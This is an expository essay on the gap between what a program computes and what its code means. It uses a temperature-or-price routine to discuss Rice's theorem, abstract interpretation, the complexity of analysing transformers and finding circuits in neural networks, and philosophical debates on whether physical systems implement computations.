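# What a program computes and what its code means: the semantic gap and the reach of explanation methods

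## Three kinds of fact about one program

The semantic gap is the difference between knowing what a program does and knowing what its code means. Anyone with full access to a computer can, in principle, record every state of the machine and every rule that takes one state to the next. That record determines what the machine will do, but it does not obviously determine what the numbers in the machine stand for, what the program is for, or which of its outputs are mistakes. Reverse engineers face this problem when they take software apart without its source code, as do researchers who can read every number inside a neural network but don't know what they represent.

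Part of the trouble is that "what a program does" covers different kinds of fact. A very small routine is enough to show how they differ.

### The routine

The routine takes a non-negative whole number x, multiplies it by 9, divides by 5, drops the remainder and adds 32. Given 20, it returns 68. Suppose a programmer wrote it in an ordinary programming language and a compiler translated that source code into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. The processor has two registers, A and B. Each is a row of 32 cells, and each cell is at either a low voltage (L) or a high one (H). Before the routine starts, the input goes into A. Here are the eight lowest-order cells of both registers for one run; the other cells stay low throughout.

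| Instruction just executed | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | LLLHLHLL | LLLLLLLL |
| load 9 into B | LLLHLHLL | LLLLHLLH |
| multiply A by B | HLHHLHLL | LLLLHLLH |
| load 5 into B | HLHHLHLL | LLLLLHLH |
| divide A by B, keep the whole part | LLHLLHLL | LLLLLHLH |
| add 32 to A | LHLLLHLL | LLLLLHLH |

The patterns in the two right-hand columns and the wiring that takes each row to the next are mechanical facts. Mechanical facts describe a system's states and the transitions between them without saying what any state stands for. The instruction names on the left add a little interpretation, since "multiply" refers to an operation on numbers and the registers hold voltages.

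To get to numbers one needs an encoding, a rule that assigns symbols to physical states. The usual rule reads H as 1 and L as 0 and takes the row as a binary numeral. Register A then holds 20, then 180, then 36, then 68. With the encoding in place one can state behavioural facts, which concern the function or the algorithm that the system computes. The function is

f(x) = ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32,

where the half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". So f(0) is 32, f(21) is 69 and f(100) is 212. The formula holds for inputs up to 477,218,588. Above that, 9x no longer fits into 32 cells and the processor loses the top of the product.

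Behavioural facts can be more or less detailed. Since 9x/5 equals x + 4x/5, a routine that computes x + ⌊4x/5⌋ + 32 has the same outputs as one that computes ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 for any integer x, but uses a different algorithm. Compilers often make such substitutions. Many would replace the division by five with a multiplication by 3,435,973,837 and discard the lowest 34 binary digits of the result, which gives the same answer. Whether two versions "behave the same" depends on what one chooses to observe. In *Endogenous Interpretation*, a working paper on undoing deliberate disguises in machine code, Nappa (2026) calls this choice the observation model and says the analyst must make it first, because two programs with equal outputs may differ in timing or memory use.

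### Two readings of the same numbers

The routine may convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or it may price an order at 1.8 per unit plus a fixed charge of 32. Every number in the run fits both interpretations.

| Number | As a temperature converter | As a price calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | degrees Celsius | units ordered |
| 180 | fifths of a Fahrenheit degree above freezing | fifths of a currency unit, for the goods |
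| 36 | Fahrenheit degrees above freezing | cost of the goods |
| 32 | freezing point of water in Fahrenheit | fixed charge |
| 68 | degrees Fahrenheit | total bill |

Meaning facts include what the values stand for, what the program is for, and what counts as an error in it. For an input of 21, the routine returns 69, though the exact result would be 69.8 whether it is used in a thermometer or to calculate a shop's bills. The registers hold the same values in both uses. The routine has a bug if the thermometer's maker promised the nearest whole degree, because the display should show 70, but 69 is correct if the shop promised to round its bills down.

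Anyone who learned the conversion formula at school will guess that the program converts temperatures. This is a good guess, but it relies on knowledge of what people tend to write programs for. Other background knowledge suggests that the input is an order quantity, because the program accepts no negative numbers. A temperature converter would need them in a cold winter, whereas people don't order negative quantities.

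Programmers encounter the same ambiguity in source code. Videla, in *Meaning and Context in Computer Programs*, imagines a reader who finds a file that defines a class of animals with a method that returns a name, and later finds a second file with exactly the same code. When run, the first returns horse, cat and dog, while the second returns values such as unicorn and mermaid. The reader learns what each class represents from its folder, one for fictional animals and one for non-fictional. Videla's reader can also compare outputs, which differ because the two classes draw on different data, but the two readings of the routine share every output.

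### Two senses of "semantics"

Programming languages do have a semantics, with exact mathematical definitions that a correct compiler has to respect. A computer scientist might raise this as an objection, but the objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "semantics".

In computer science, a semantics for a language assigns a meaning to each construct in it. Operational semantics does this with rules for how an instruction changes the state of an abstract machine, where a state is a list of the variables' current values. The rule for the assignment a := E is that if the expression E has the value v in state s, executing the assignment in s produces a state identical to s except that a has the value v. Suppose the routine's source code was the single line a := 9*a/5 + 32, with whole-number division. If a is 20, the right-hand side is 68, so in the next state a is 68 and everything else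 is unchanged. Denotational semantics assigns to a program a function from states to states. The function may be partial, because a program that never stops has no final state. The routine's function maps each state to the same state with the value of a replaced by ⌊9a/5⌋ + 32. Axiomatic semantics provides proof rules, which can be used to derive "a is 68" after the line from "a is 20" before it.

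These rules all describe behaviour and don't mention degrees or prices, and renaming the variable would not change that. *Meaning and Reference in Programming Languages* (2025), an article in the philosophy of computer science, considers the suggestion that a variable called temp refers to an outside temperature. It argues that programs may well represent external magnitudes, but not because of the semantics of their language. The semantics relates the code to the operations of an abstract machine, and the developers' intentions are needed to tie those operations to a particular physical machine. This conclusion covers only programs that simulate some system. The article sets aside reactive programs, which interact continuously with their surroundings, so its argument would need further work to apply to a routine inside a working thermometer.

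Philosophers of language mostly use "semantics" differently, for the relation between symbols and what they are about, such as the name "Venus" and the planet. In *How Many Realities Fit Into a Program?*, Speicher, Nonnen and Mügge write that a programming language's semantics describes how a machine will operate, but that programs also "have meaning in an additional sense", which comes at least partly from the domain where people apply them. People disagree about whether this additional meaning is part of what a program is. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) surveys the debate over whether one can characterise an algorithm entirely in the language of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of computation) or has to mention a purpose in the world.

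The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objects to leaving the two senses side by side. According to his publisher, he argues in *Computational Reflections* (2026) that computer science has spread confusion by taking over semantic vocabulary for mechanistic concepts. His much earlier *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* claimed that the semantics of natural languages and of computational formalisms are fundamentally the same subject, because the concept of computation itself rests on interpretation. This is partly right, since somebody has to read the voltages as numerals before there is any function to discuss, so even a behavioural fact involves interpretation. But agreeing that the voltages represent numbers does not establish that the numbers represent temperatures, so both readings of the routine remain available.

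### Uses of the phrase "semantic gap"

The phrase "semantic gap" has the same ambiguity. In computer security it is used in virtual-machine introspection, which means watching an operating system from outside through the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. A hypervisor has direct access to processor registers and memory pages, but the security rules people want to enforce concern files and processes. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, defines the semantic gap as this disparity. Its example is listing the processes running in the watched system. A typical tool takes the layout of a process record from the Linux kernel's source code, finds the head of the process list in memory and follows pointers from record to record, using the layout to interpret the raw bytes of each one.

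In this setting the information is usually available, since the watched kernel works from the same bytes, and the tool mainly needs to know how they are laid out. Fu and Lin's *Space Traveling across VM* presents a technique for bridging the gap automatically. However, Jain and colleagues point out that existing solutions all assume the watched operating system is benign, and a malicious one can keep a process off the list.

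In decompilation, the reconstruction of readable, source-like code from machine code, "semantic gap" means the distance between the machine code and source-level meaning. The machine code may not contain enough information to recover that meaning. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) explains that compilation drops comments, most names and much of the information about data types. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring variable names, shows two different C loops that compile to the same assembly code (the human-readable form of machine instructions), so a decompiler cannot tell which one the programmer wrote. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (2026) uses the term for the damage that aggressive optimisation and deliberate obfuscation do to a program's structure. The problem is as much that the code becomes hard to read as that information is lost, and decompilers then produce fragments with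 mangled logic.

Nappa distinguishes provenance from observable behaviour, which the decompilation usage treats as one thing. Provenance is the names, types and module structure in the source, along with its makers' intent. A transformation that preserves behaviour must, by definition, keep everything needed to reproduce that behaviour, but it may remove anything else. For example, a compiler can delete the name celsius_to_fahrenheit from the routine, and the processor will still convert 20 to 68.

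Knowing a program's provenance does not settle its meaning. The deleted name, if recovered, would be strong evidence for the temperature reading, but such evidence can mislead. Rugaber (1995), in *Program Comprehension*, observes that the hints in names and comments are informal and tend to go out of date as a program changes. He leaves it to a human reader who knows both the application and the programming language to reconstruct the mapping between them. The gap that the routine illustrates is therefore wider than the decompiler's, because it runs from the mechanical and behavioural facts to the meaning facts. A perfect copy of the source code would narrow this gap but might not close it.

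### Four reasons for not having a fact

An analyst can have the complete mechanical record of a program and still lack some fact about it. This can happen for four different reasons, and "the gap cannot be closed" means something different for each.

The mechanics may not determine the fact, in which case it is underdetermined. A weather station and a warehouse could both run the routine, with identical registers at every step, and differ in what the output stands for. If two cases have the same record but different answers, no function can map the record to the answer, so neither more computing power nor a better algorithm will help. *CoDe-R* (2026), a paper on improving decompiler output with language models, describes the same problem for source code, since compilers often map distinct sources to identical assembly. Nobody can close the gap from these facts alone, but other facts may close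 it, such as the label on the display or an explanation from the programmer. It is disputed whether enough physical facts about wiring, history and use would determine every meaning fact.

No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program with unlimited memory, whether that program computes the same function as the routine. This undecidability follows from Rice's theorem on the properties of computed functions. It applies to the whole class of questions, while the code of each individual program still determines a yes or no answer. An analyst may be able to prove the answer for a particular program in an afternoon, and the routine itself is easy to analyze because it has no loops. So the claim that the gap cannot be closed means only that no one method closes it for all programs. This limit is also unrelated to whether the routine's numbers are temperatures or prices. A hypothetical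 device that answered every such question about computed functions correctly would still leave both readings open, because it would work from the code, which is the same on both.

Real machines have finite memory, so exhaustive search could in principle answer any question about their behaviour, and the obstacle is computing time. Checking the routine on every possible input takes 2³² runs, about 4.3 billion, which a computer doing a billion runs a second finishes in under five seconds. A routine with 128 bits of input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to check them all.

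Some methods do better than brute force, and Nappa collects results on what they can and cannot do. An analyst with an explicit list of a machine's n states and m transitions can compute the smallest system with the same branching behaviour in time on the order of m log n, but n grows exponentially with the number of bits in memory. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the smaller system only has to produce the same sequences of observable steps and may have several possible next states at a given point. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows an efficient method for them. Some programs also use cryptography to hide a compact description of what they do, much as a stored password hash lets a computer check a guess quickly without revealing the password. In all these cases,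 a program can be quick to run even when recognising what it does takes a great deal of computation. "The gap cannot be closed" then means that nobody can close it by known methods within some limit on computation, and a faster algorithm or a broken cipher could later make the claim false.

The remaining possibility is that somebody has already computed the fact but does not understand it. An engineer can step through the optimised version of the routine and predict every register value correctly without noticing that multiplying by 3,435,973,837 and dropping the last 34 binary digits is a division by five. Rugaber reports a model by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman with three levels of comprehension: what each line does, what the algorithms and data are, and what the program does overall. A reader can have either the lowest or the highest level without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia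 of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out one view on which a machine that executes an addition program does not understand that it is adding and does not need to, though knowing that the program adds may help a person follow the code. For this kind of fact, a claim that the gap cannot be closed is a claim about particular readers, with the knowledge and time they have, and a better explanation may be enough to refute it. Readers can fail to understand meaning facts too. Someone who has never met the Fahrenheit scale can read in the specification that the output is a temperature and still not know why the routine adds 32.

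## What no general procedure can compute from code

The routine is easy to analyse because it has no loops, but most useful programs have them, and some run forever on some inputs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no single method can determine what every such program computes.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns programs written in a language that can express every computable function and run on a machine with unlimited memory. Each program computes a partial function, which has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. A property of programs is extensional if programs that compute the same partial function either all have it or all lack it. For example, computing ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 is an extensional property, but containing a multiplication instruction is not, because another program can compute the same function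 by repeated addition. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does.

In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem is that no program decides a non-trivial extensional property. Deciding a property means halting on every piece of code with a correct yes or no. (Rice himself worked with the set of numbers a program can output, rather than with the function it computes.)

The routine is enough to show why. Suppose somebody had a program called Check that takes any code and answers yes if that code computes ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 for every x, and no otherwise. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t:

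```
t(n):
    run a on i and discard the result
    return ⌊9n/5⌋ + 32
```

If a halts on i, then t reaches its second line whatever n is, so it computes the routine's function. If a runs forever on i, then t never returns anything, so it does not compute that function. Check's answer about t therefore shows whether a halts on i. Writing t requires copying the code of a but not running it, and Check always halts by assumption. So Check would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops.

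No program Halts(a, i) can correctly determine, for all code a and input i, whether a stops when run on i. If such a program existed, one could write a program d that takes code a, loops forever if Halts(a, a) returns yes, and stops if it returns no. When d runs on its own code, it stops if and only if Halts returns no for it. So Halts is wrong about d, and neither Halts nor Check can exist.

The same argument works for any non-trivial extensional property. A program that never halts either has the property or lacks it, and because the property is non-trivial, some other program differs from it in this respect. With that other program's code as the second line of t, a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting.

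The difficulty remains even when the program being examined always halts. We can change t so that it runs a on i for only n steps, returns 0 if a has stopped by then, and returns ⌊9n/5⌋ + 32 otherwise. This version always halts, and it computes the routine's function if and only if a never halts on i. Rice proved a similar result for his sets and noted that it holds even for primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start.

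A weaker tool would output yes when a program has the property and otherwise might run forever without an answer. Such a tool exists for some properties. For example, one can find every program that ever outputs 68 by running all programs on all inputs in alternating slices of time and recording each program when it outputs 68. But Rice also proved that, for any infinite set of numbers, no procedure can list all the programs whose outputs make up exactly that set. The routine's outputs, 32, 33, 35, 37 and so on, form such a set if memory is unlimited.

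### Proofs and approximations

Rice added at once that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". One example is the compiler's trick of dividing a 32-bit number x by five through a multiplication by 3,435,973,837. Dropping the last 34 binary digits of the product amounts to dividing by 2³⁴ and rounding down. Five times 3,435,973,837 is 2³⁴ + 1, so before rounding the result is

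x/5 + x/(5 · 2³⁴).

Since x is below 2³², the second term is less than 1/20. The fractional part of x/5 is at most 4/5, so adding the second term never carries the result up to the next whole number. This proves the trick correct for all 4.3 billion inputs without testing any of them.

Rice's theorem also allows methods that handle every program but sometimes fail to give a definite answer. Abstract interpretation is a general theory of such methods. An analyser runs the program once on a description of many inputs, instead of once for each input. The descriptions it can use form its abstract domain. Intervals are a simple choice of domain. Suppose the routine's input lies between 0 and 100. Multiplying by 9 puts register A in [0, 900], dividing by 5 puts it in [0, 180], and adding 32 puts it in [32, 212]. This single pass proves that none of the 101 inputs overflows a 32-bit register and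 that no output exceeds 212.

The calculation is sound, which means that each interval contains every value the register can take, but it may also contain values the register never takes. For example, 34 lies in [32, 212], but the routine returns 33 for an input of 1 and 35 for an input of 2, and never returns 34. An engineer who used this analysis to check that the output is never 34 would get a false alarm.

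The analysis can lose more or less precision depending on how the programmer wrote the code. Since 9x/5 equals 2x − x/5, the formula 2x − ⌈x/5⌉ + 32, where ⌈ ⌉ means "round up", gives the same output as the routine for every whole number x. For this version, the analysis computes the intervals [0, 200] for 2x and [0, 20] for ⌈x/5⌉. It doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x, so it bounds the difference by [−20, 200] and the final result by [12, 232], which is less precise than its result for the original routine.

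In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) study programs whose analysis is exact for a given set of inputs, meaning that the abstract computation yields the same result as abstracting the program's true results. They prove that no procedure can list all and only these programs, except in two trivial domains, one that keeps all information and one that reduces everything to "don't know". So there is no general way to tell in advance whether an analysis will be exact. However, a procedure can list a selection of these programs that together show every behaviour found in the class.

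### Finite machines and the cost of checking them

Rice's theorem does not apply to a machine with bounded memory and bounded inputs, because its proof relies on the halting problem being undecidable, and for such a machine halting is decidable. A machine with b bits of state has at most 2ᵇ states. If it receives no further input, then after 2ᵇ steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so one can decide whether it halts by counting steps. The remaining obstacle is the number of steps this can take, which grows exponentially with b.

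A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs of 100 tokens. Checking them all is possible only in principle, because a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 10⁴⁵³ years.

A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration, but there are results on what any method can achieve in the worst case. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, in a form that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, which is about the simplest question about its overall behaviour. They prove that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers that compute with unlimited precision. It becomes decidable if the length of the text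 is limited. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit n is written as a row of n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where a few digits can represent an enormous length.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a text that the transformer accepts. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no one knows how to solve them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NEXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time solution. Sälzer and colleagues also show that, for transformers that use a fixed number of bits for each value, as real ones do, the question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NEXPTIME-complete problems.

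*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) traces the difficulty to how much a small transformer can encode. In the paper's model, each position in the text attends only to the other position with the highest score. The paper constructs transformers of size polynomial in N that count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. The smallest equivalent finite automaton, a machine with an explicit list of states that reads the text one symbol at a time, can be doubly exponentially larger. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so any general method needs memory exponential in their size.

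These are worst-case results, and the proofs use transformers designed to be difficult to analyse. They rule out a fast method that works for all transformers, but they do not show how hard it is to analyse one produced by ordinary training.

The structure of a particular system can make a large difference. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) illustrates this by examining when one can remove an input from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. If a compact circuit of logic gates defines the system, checking a single removal is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a pair of cases that differ only in the removed input and require different decisions.

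Simas then examines a classifier of handwritten digits whose input consists of sixteen image blocks with four possible values each, which makes 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. Eleven of the blocks are enough to fix every prediction on 510 test inputs, but fifteen are needed over all possible inputs, so a conclusion drawn from test data may not hold for the whole range of inputs. He could prove the second result without checking every input because the classifier is a decision tree, and each leaf gives the same prediction for a whole box of inputs. A set of blocks is insufficient if two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every block in the set, so he only had to compare the leaves.

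### Shrinking a finite-state system

An analyst might compute the smallest machine that behaves the same way as a large one and study that, rather than querying the large machine one question at a time. Nappa collects the classical results on when this is feasible.

The answer depends partly on what "behaves the same way" means. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another picks one of the two at random when the coin drops. Both can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are trace equivalent. But they branch differently, because only the first still offers both options after the coin drops. Branching bisimilarity is a stricter relation that requires each machine to match every observable step of the other and to keep the same options open along the way. Unobservable steps that change no options don't count, so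 padding a program with dummy instructions makes no difference.

Given an explicit list of n states and m transitions, the partition refinement algorithm finds the smallest branching-bisimilar system in time that grows as m log n. It starts with all states in one group and splits a group whenever some of its states can make a particular step into a certain group and others cannot. It counts both observable and unobservable steps, except unobservable steps that stay inside a group. When no more splits are possible, it merges each group into a single state. The result is unique apart from the names of the states.

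The catch is the explicit list, since the routine's two 32-bit registers alone have 2⁶⁴ possible contents, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

A system is deterministic if every state has at most one successor for each observable step. For two deterministic systems, trace equivalence and branching bisimilarity coincide, so the smallest deterministic equivalent is also quick to compute from the list. Nondeterministic systems, which may have several successors for the same step, can be far smaller. For example, a machine might read a stream of L and H and allow a stop signal only if the symbol twenty places back was H. A deterministic version must store the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, plus one for having stopped, or 1,048,577 in total. A nondeterministic version needs only 22 states. On any H, it may either stay in its current state or start counting to twenty, and a stop signal is possible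 if one of these counts has just finished.

But finding such short descriptions is hard in general. Deciding whether a deterministic machine has a trace-equivalent nondeterministic version with at most a given number of states is PSPACE-complete, and there may be several smallest versions. The easy problem can start from the same machine and differs only in what the analyst accepts as a simplification.

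### Finding circuits in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a chosen behaviour of the whole. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard such searches are in multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also occur as components of transformers. Its central problem is to find at most u neurons that give the same output as the full network when everything else is removed. In the local version, the outputs must match on a given input, and in the global version, on every possible input.

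| What the researcher looks for | On a given input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that suffice for the behaviour | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that every sufficient circuit draws on | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | polynomial time | open |

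A proposed circuit is easier to check in the local version of the first problem than in the global version. For one input, the researcher runs the circuit and the network and compares the outputs. Checking all inputs requires a search for a counterexample, which puts the global problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Researchers can efficiently translate the local problem into a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well, but they know of no such translation for the global one.

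Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also intractable, under all five notions of approximation they consider. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits does not remove the difficulty either.

The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which is easy to find. Removing neurons one at a time, in any order, eventually reaches a neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, because the full network reproduces the behaviour and, in any interesting case, the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit. The circuit needs that neuron, but any number of its other neurons may be superfluous.

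Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of existing methods. A well-known algorithm for automated circuit discovery tests components one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would account for circuits that look convincing on test data but contain unnecessary parts and fail elsewhere.

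Their theorems again concern the worst case, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. But that evidence comes largely from the failures of current heuristics, and a poor heuristic can fail even on an easy problem.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what "minimal" should mean for a circuit. Their toy network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six parts by exclusive or, an operation in which two equal values cancel out. The first part computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The whole network therefore returns x₂, as do the first three parts on their own. Removing any one of those three changes the result, but removing the second and third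 together does not, since they cancel. A search that deletes one component at a time can stop at these three parts and miss the smallest circuit, which is the first part alone. Hadad and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for cases where adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search then ends at a circuit that no combination of deletions can shrink while keeping it faithful, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

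Hadad and colleagues also replace tests on sample inputs with proofs. They connect the network and a candidate circuit to the same input and use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, to show that the two never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around given images. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, testing on samples took 0.23 seconds per circuit on average, but only 46.5% of the resulting circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. The version with proofs took about 50 minutes, and all of its circuits stayed faithful. They were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16. The guarantee covers only inputs near the chosen images, and they acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

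### What unlimited computation would leave open

Textbooks often summarise Rice's theorem by saying that all non-trivial semantic properties of programs are undecidable. "Semantic" here only means "extensional", that is, dependent only on the function the program computes, so the theorem does not prove that nobody can compute what a program means.

The temperature reading and the price reading fit the same code, so whether the routine is about temperature is not a property of the code, extensional or otherwise. The theorem therefore does not apply to this question. A calculator with unlimited power could solve every problem in this section, but its answers would describe only the routine's behaviour, which is the same on both readings.

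## Which computation a physical system performs

The routine adds 32 only if somebody reads a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and nothing in the wiring requires this reading. So physics alone may not determine even the behavioural facts, such as which function a device computes.

### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation depends on an observer. Their simplest example is a two-input gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

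| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With 5 V as 1 | With 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A certain logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the gate computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 5 volts means 0 and 0 volts means 1, the same gate computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1.

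Both descriptions predict the same behavior from the gate. Suppose the gate controls a safe with two keys. Turning a key puts 5 volts on one input, and the safe opens when the output reaches 5 volts. "The safe opens if someone has turned key 1 and key 2" and "the safe stays shut if key 1 or key 2 is unturned" are the same rule.

One could also choose the encoding separately for each of the three wires. The eight ways to do this give eight different functions. In each function's truth table, one row's output differs from the other three. No choice of encoding gives exclusive or, whose outputs split two and two, and none gives a constant. The wiring therefore rules out half of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. For a gate with n inputs, at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions fit. With five inputs, that is 64 out of about 4.3 billion.

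In a second reading of the routine, H is 0 and L is 1, so a register that held x now holds 4,294,967,295 − x. The run that took 20 to 68 now takes 4,294,967,275 to 4,294,967,227, and the instruction that added 32 now subtracts 32. Some devices compute the same function under both readings. For example, a three-input gate whose output is high when at least two inputs are high and low when at least two are low returns the majority value under either reading.

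### Putnam's argument

These encodings assign one fixed symbol to each voltage on a wire. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam allowed much freer assignments and argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. This argument undermines the view that mental states are computational states, which, as Bishop and Nasuto point out, Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish.

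The argument needs three premises:

1. A system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to computational states makes its physical changes match the steps of the computation.
2. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same physical state twice during the period in question, because heat, light and vibration keep changing it.
3. Any mapping is acceptable, including one that somebody draws up as a list after the event.

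Suppose somebody records the complete physical state of a rock at six successive moments and labels the states r₀ to r₅. The routine's run on the input 20 also has six stages, so we can pair the states with the stages one to one.

| Rock | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register A | 20 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 36 | 68 |
| Register B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The laws of physics take r₀ to r₁, and the routine takes the registers from 20 and 0 to 20 and 9. The other steps match in the same way, so by the first premise the rock has computed that f(20) is 68. If a computation returns to an earlier state, several rock states can share a label. For a switch that alternates between on and off, r₀, r₂ and r₄ count as on and the others as off. The second premise ensures that no rock state needs two labels.

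If this is right, "the rock runs the routine" is as true as "the processor runs the routine", and we learn almost nothing about a system from being told that it computes f. The first premise, as it stands, doesn't require the system to do any of the calculation, so the argument survives the obvious objection that the rock did none of it because whoever drew up the list had to work out 180, 36 and 68 beforehand. Most replies to Putnam therefore accept the second premise and restrict which mappings count.

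### Searle's argument

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle similarly argued that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. But he thought a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, and he based his case on a different argument.

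John Searle takes computation to be the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. He argues that physics does not define what a symbol is, or when two objects are instances of the same symbol, since cogs, water pipes and voltages can all serve as 0s and 1s. He infers that a physical process contains symbols only relative to an observer who treats it that way. Nobody could therefore discover that a brain, or anything else, is a computer in its own right, because people can only assign a computation to it. This argument concerns the step from physics to symbols, while his better-known Chinese room argument concerned the step from symbols to meanings.

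Searle contrasts computers with hearts and carburettors. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone calls it. Engineers can make a carburettor from brass or steel but not from pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle thinks a computer has no such effect to produce, so it can be made from anything we can assign the labels to.

The weak point is the inference that computation depends on an observer. Physics has no special term for spirals either, and a snail shell and a galaxy can both be spirals although they are made of different things, yet nobody has to assign the shape to them. A pattern of causes and effects could be as abstract as a spiral and as independent of observers. Searle allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a running text editor. He denies that finding it would be enough to show that his brain is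 computing, just as a chair-shaped object in nature doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it as one.

The remaining dispute is partly about the word "computation". If a computation is a causal pattern, people can discover computations, and Searle's argument doesn't show otherwise. If it is a use somebody makes of such a pattern, Searle is right, but the pattern may still determine which uses are possible.

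### Other inputs and separate parts

The rock's list covers a single run. If the input had been 21, the processor would have finished with 69 in register A, but the list has no entry for 21 and gives no reason to expect that the rock would have done anything corresponding to it. David Chalmers used this point to reply to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), arguing that a mapping must also hold for counterfactual states, those the system would have entered under other conditions. Ma and Kanai defend the same idea in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They concede that a single run fits many computations, but argue that a real mechanism is an organised space of possible runs, which far fewer computations fit.

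This condition excludes the rock, but it is too weak by itself. Consider a device with a dial that someone sets to the input and a clock that then counts from 0 to 5. One can map each combination of dial position and clock reading to the register contents that the routine would have after that many steps. When the clock reaches 5, the mapping assigns 68 in register A to dial position 20, and 69 to position 21. This mapping is correct for every input on the dial, although the device only counts to 5.

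Chalmers also requires the computation's parts to correspond to parts of the system. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), he represents a computation as a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components instead of a single undivided item. The corresponding parts of the physical system must affect one another as the components do. No part of the dial-and-clock device can be register A, because the dial stands still while A changes from 20 to 180, and the clock shows the same reading whatever the input was.

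| Mapping | Fits the actual run | Fits other inputs | Gives each register its own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, with a list for the input 20 | yes | no | no |
| Dial and clock | yes | yes | no |
| Processor, with H as 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Processor, with H as 0 and the mirrored function | yes | yes | yes |

Chalmers's two conditions thus dispose of the invented mappings but cannot choose between the two readings of the processor.

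### Which voltages count as the same digit

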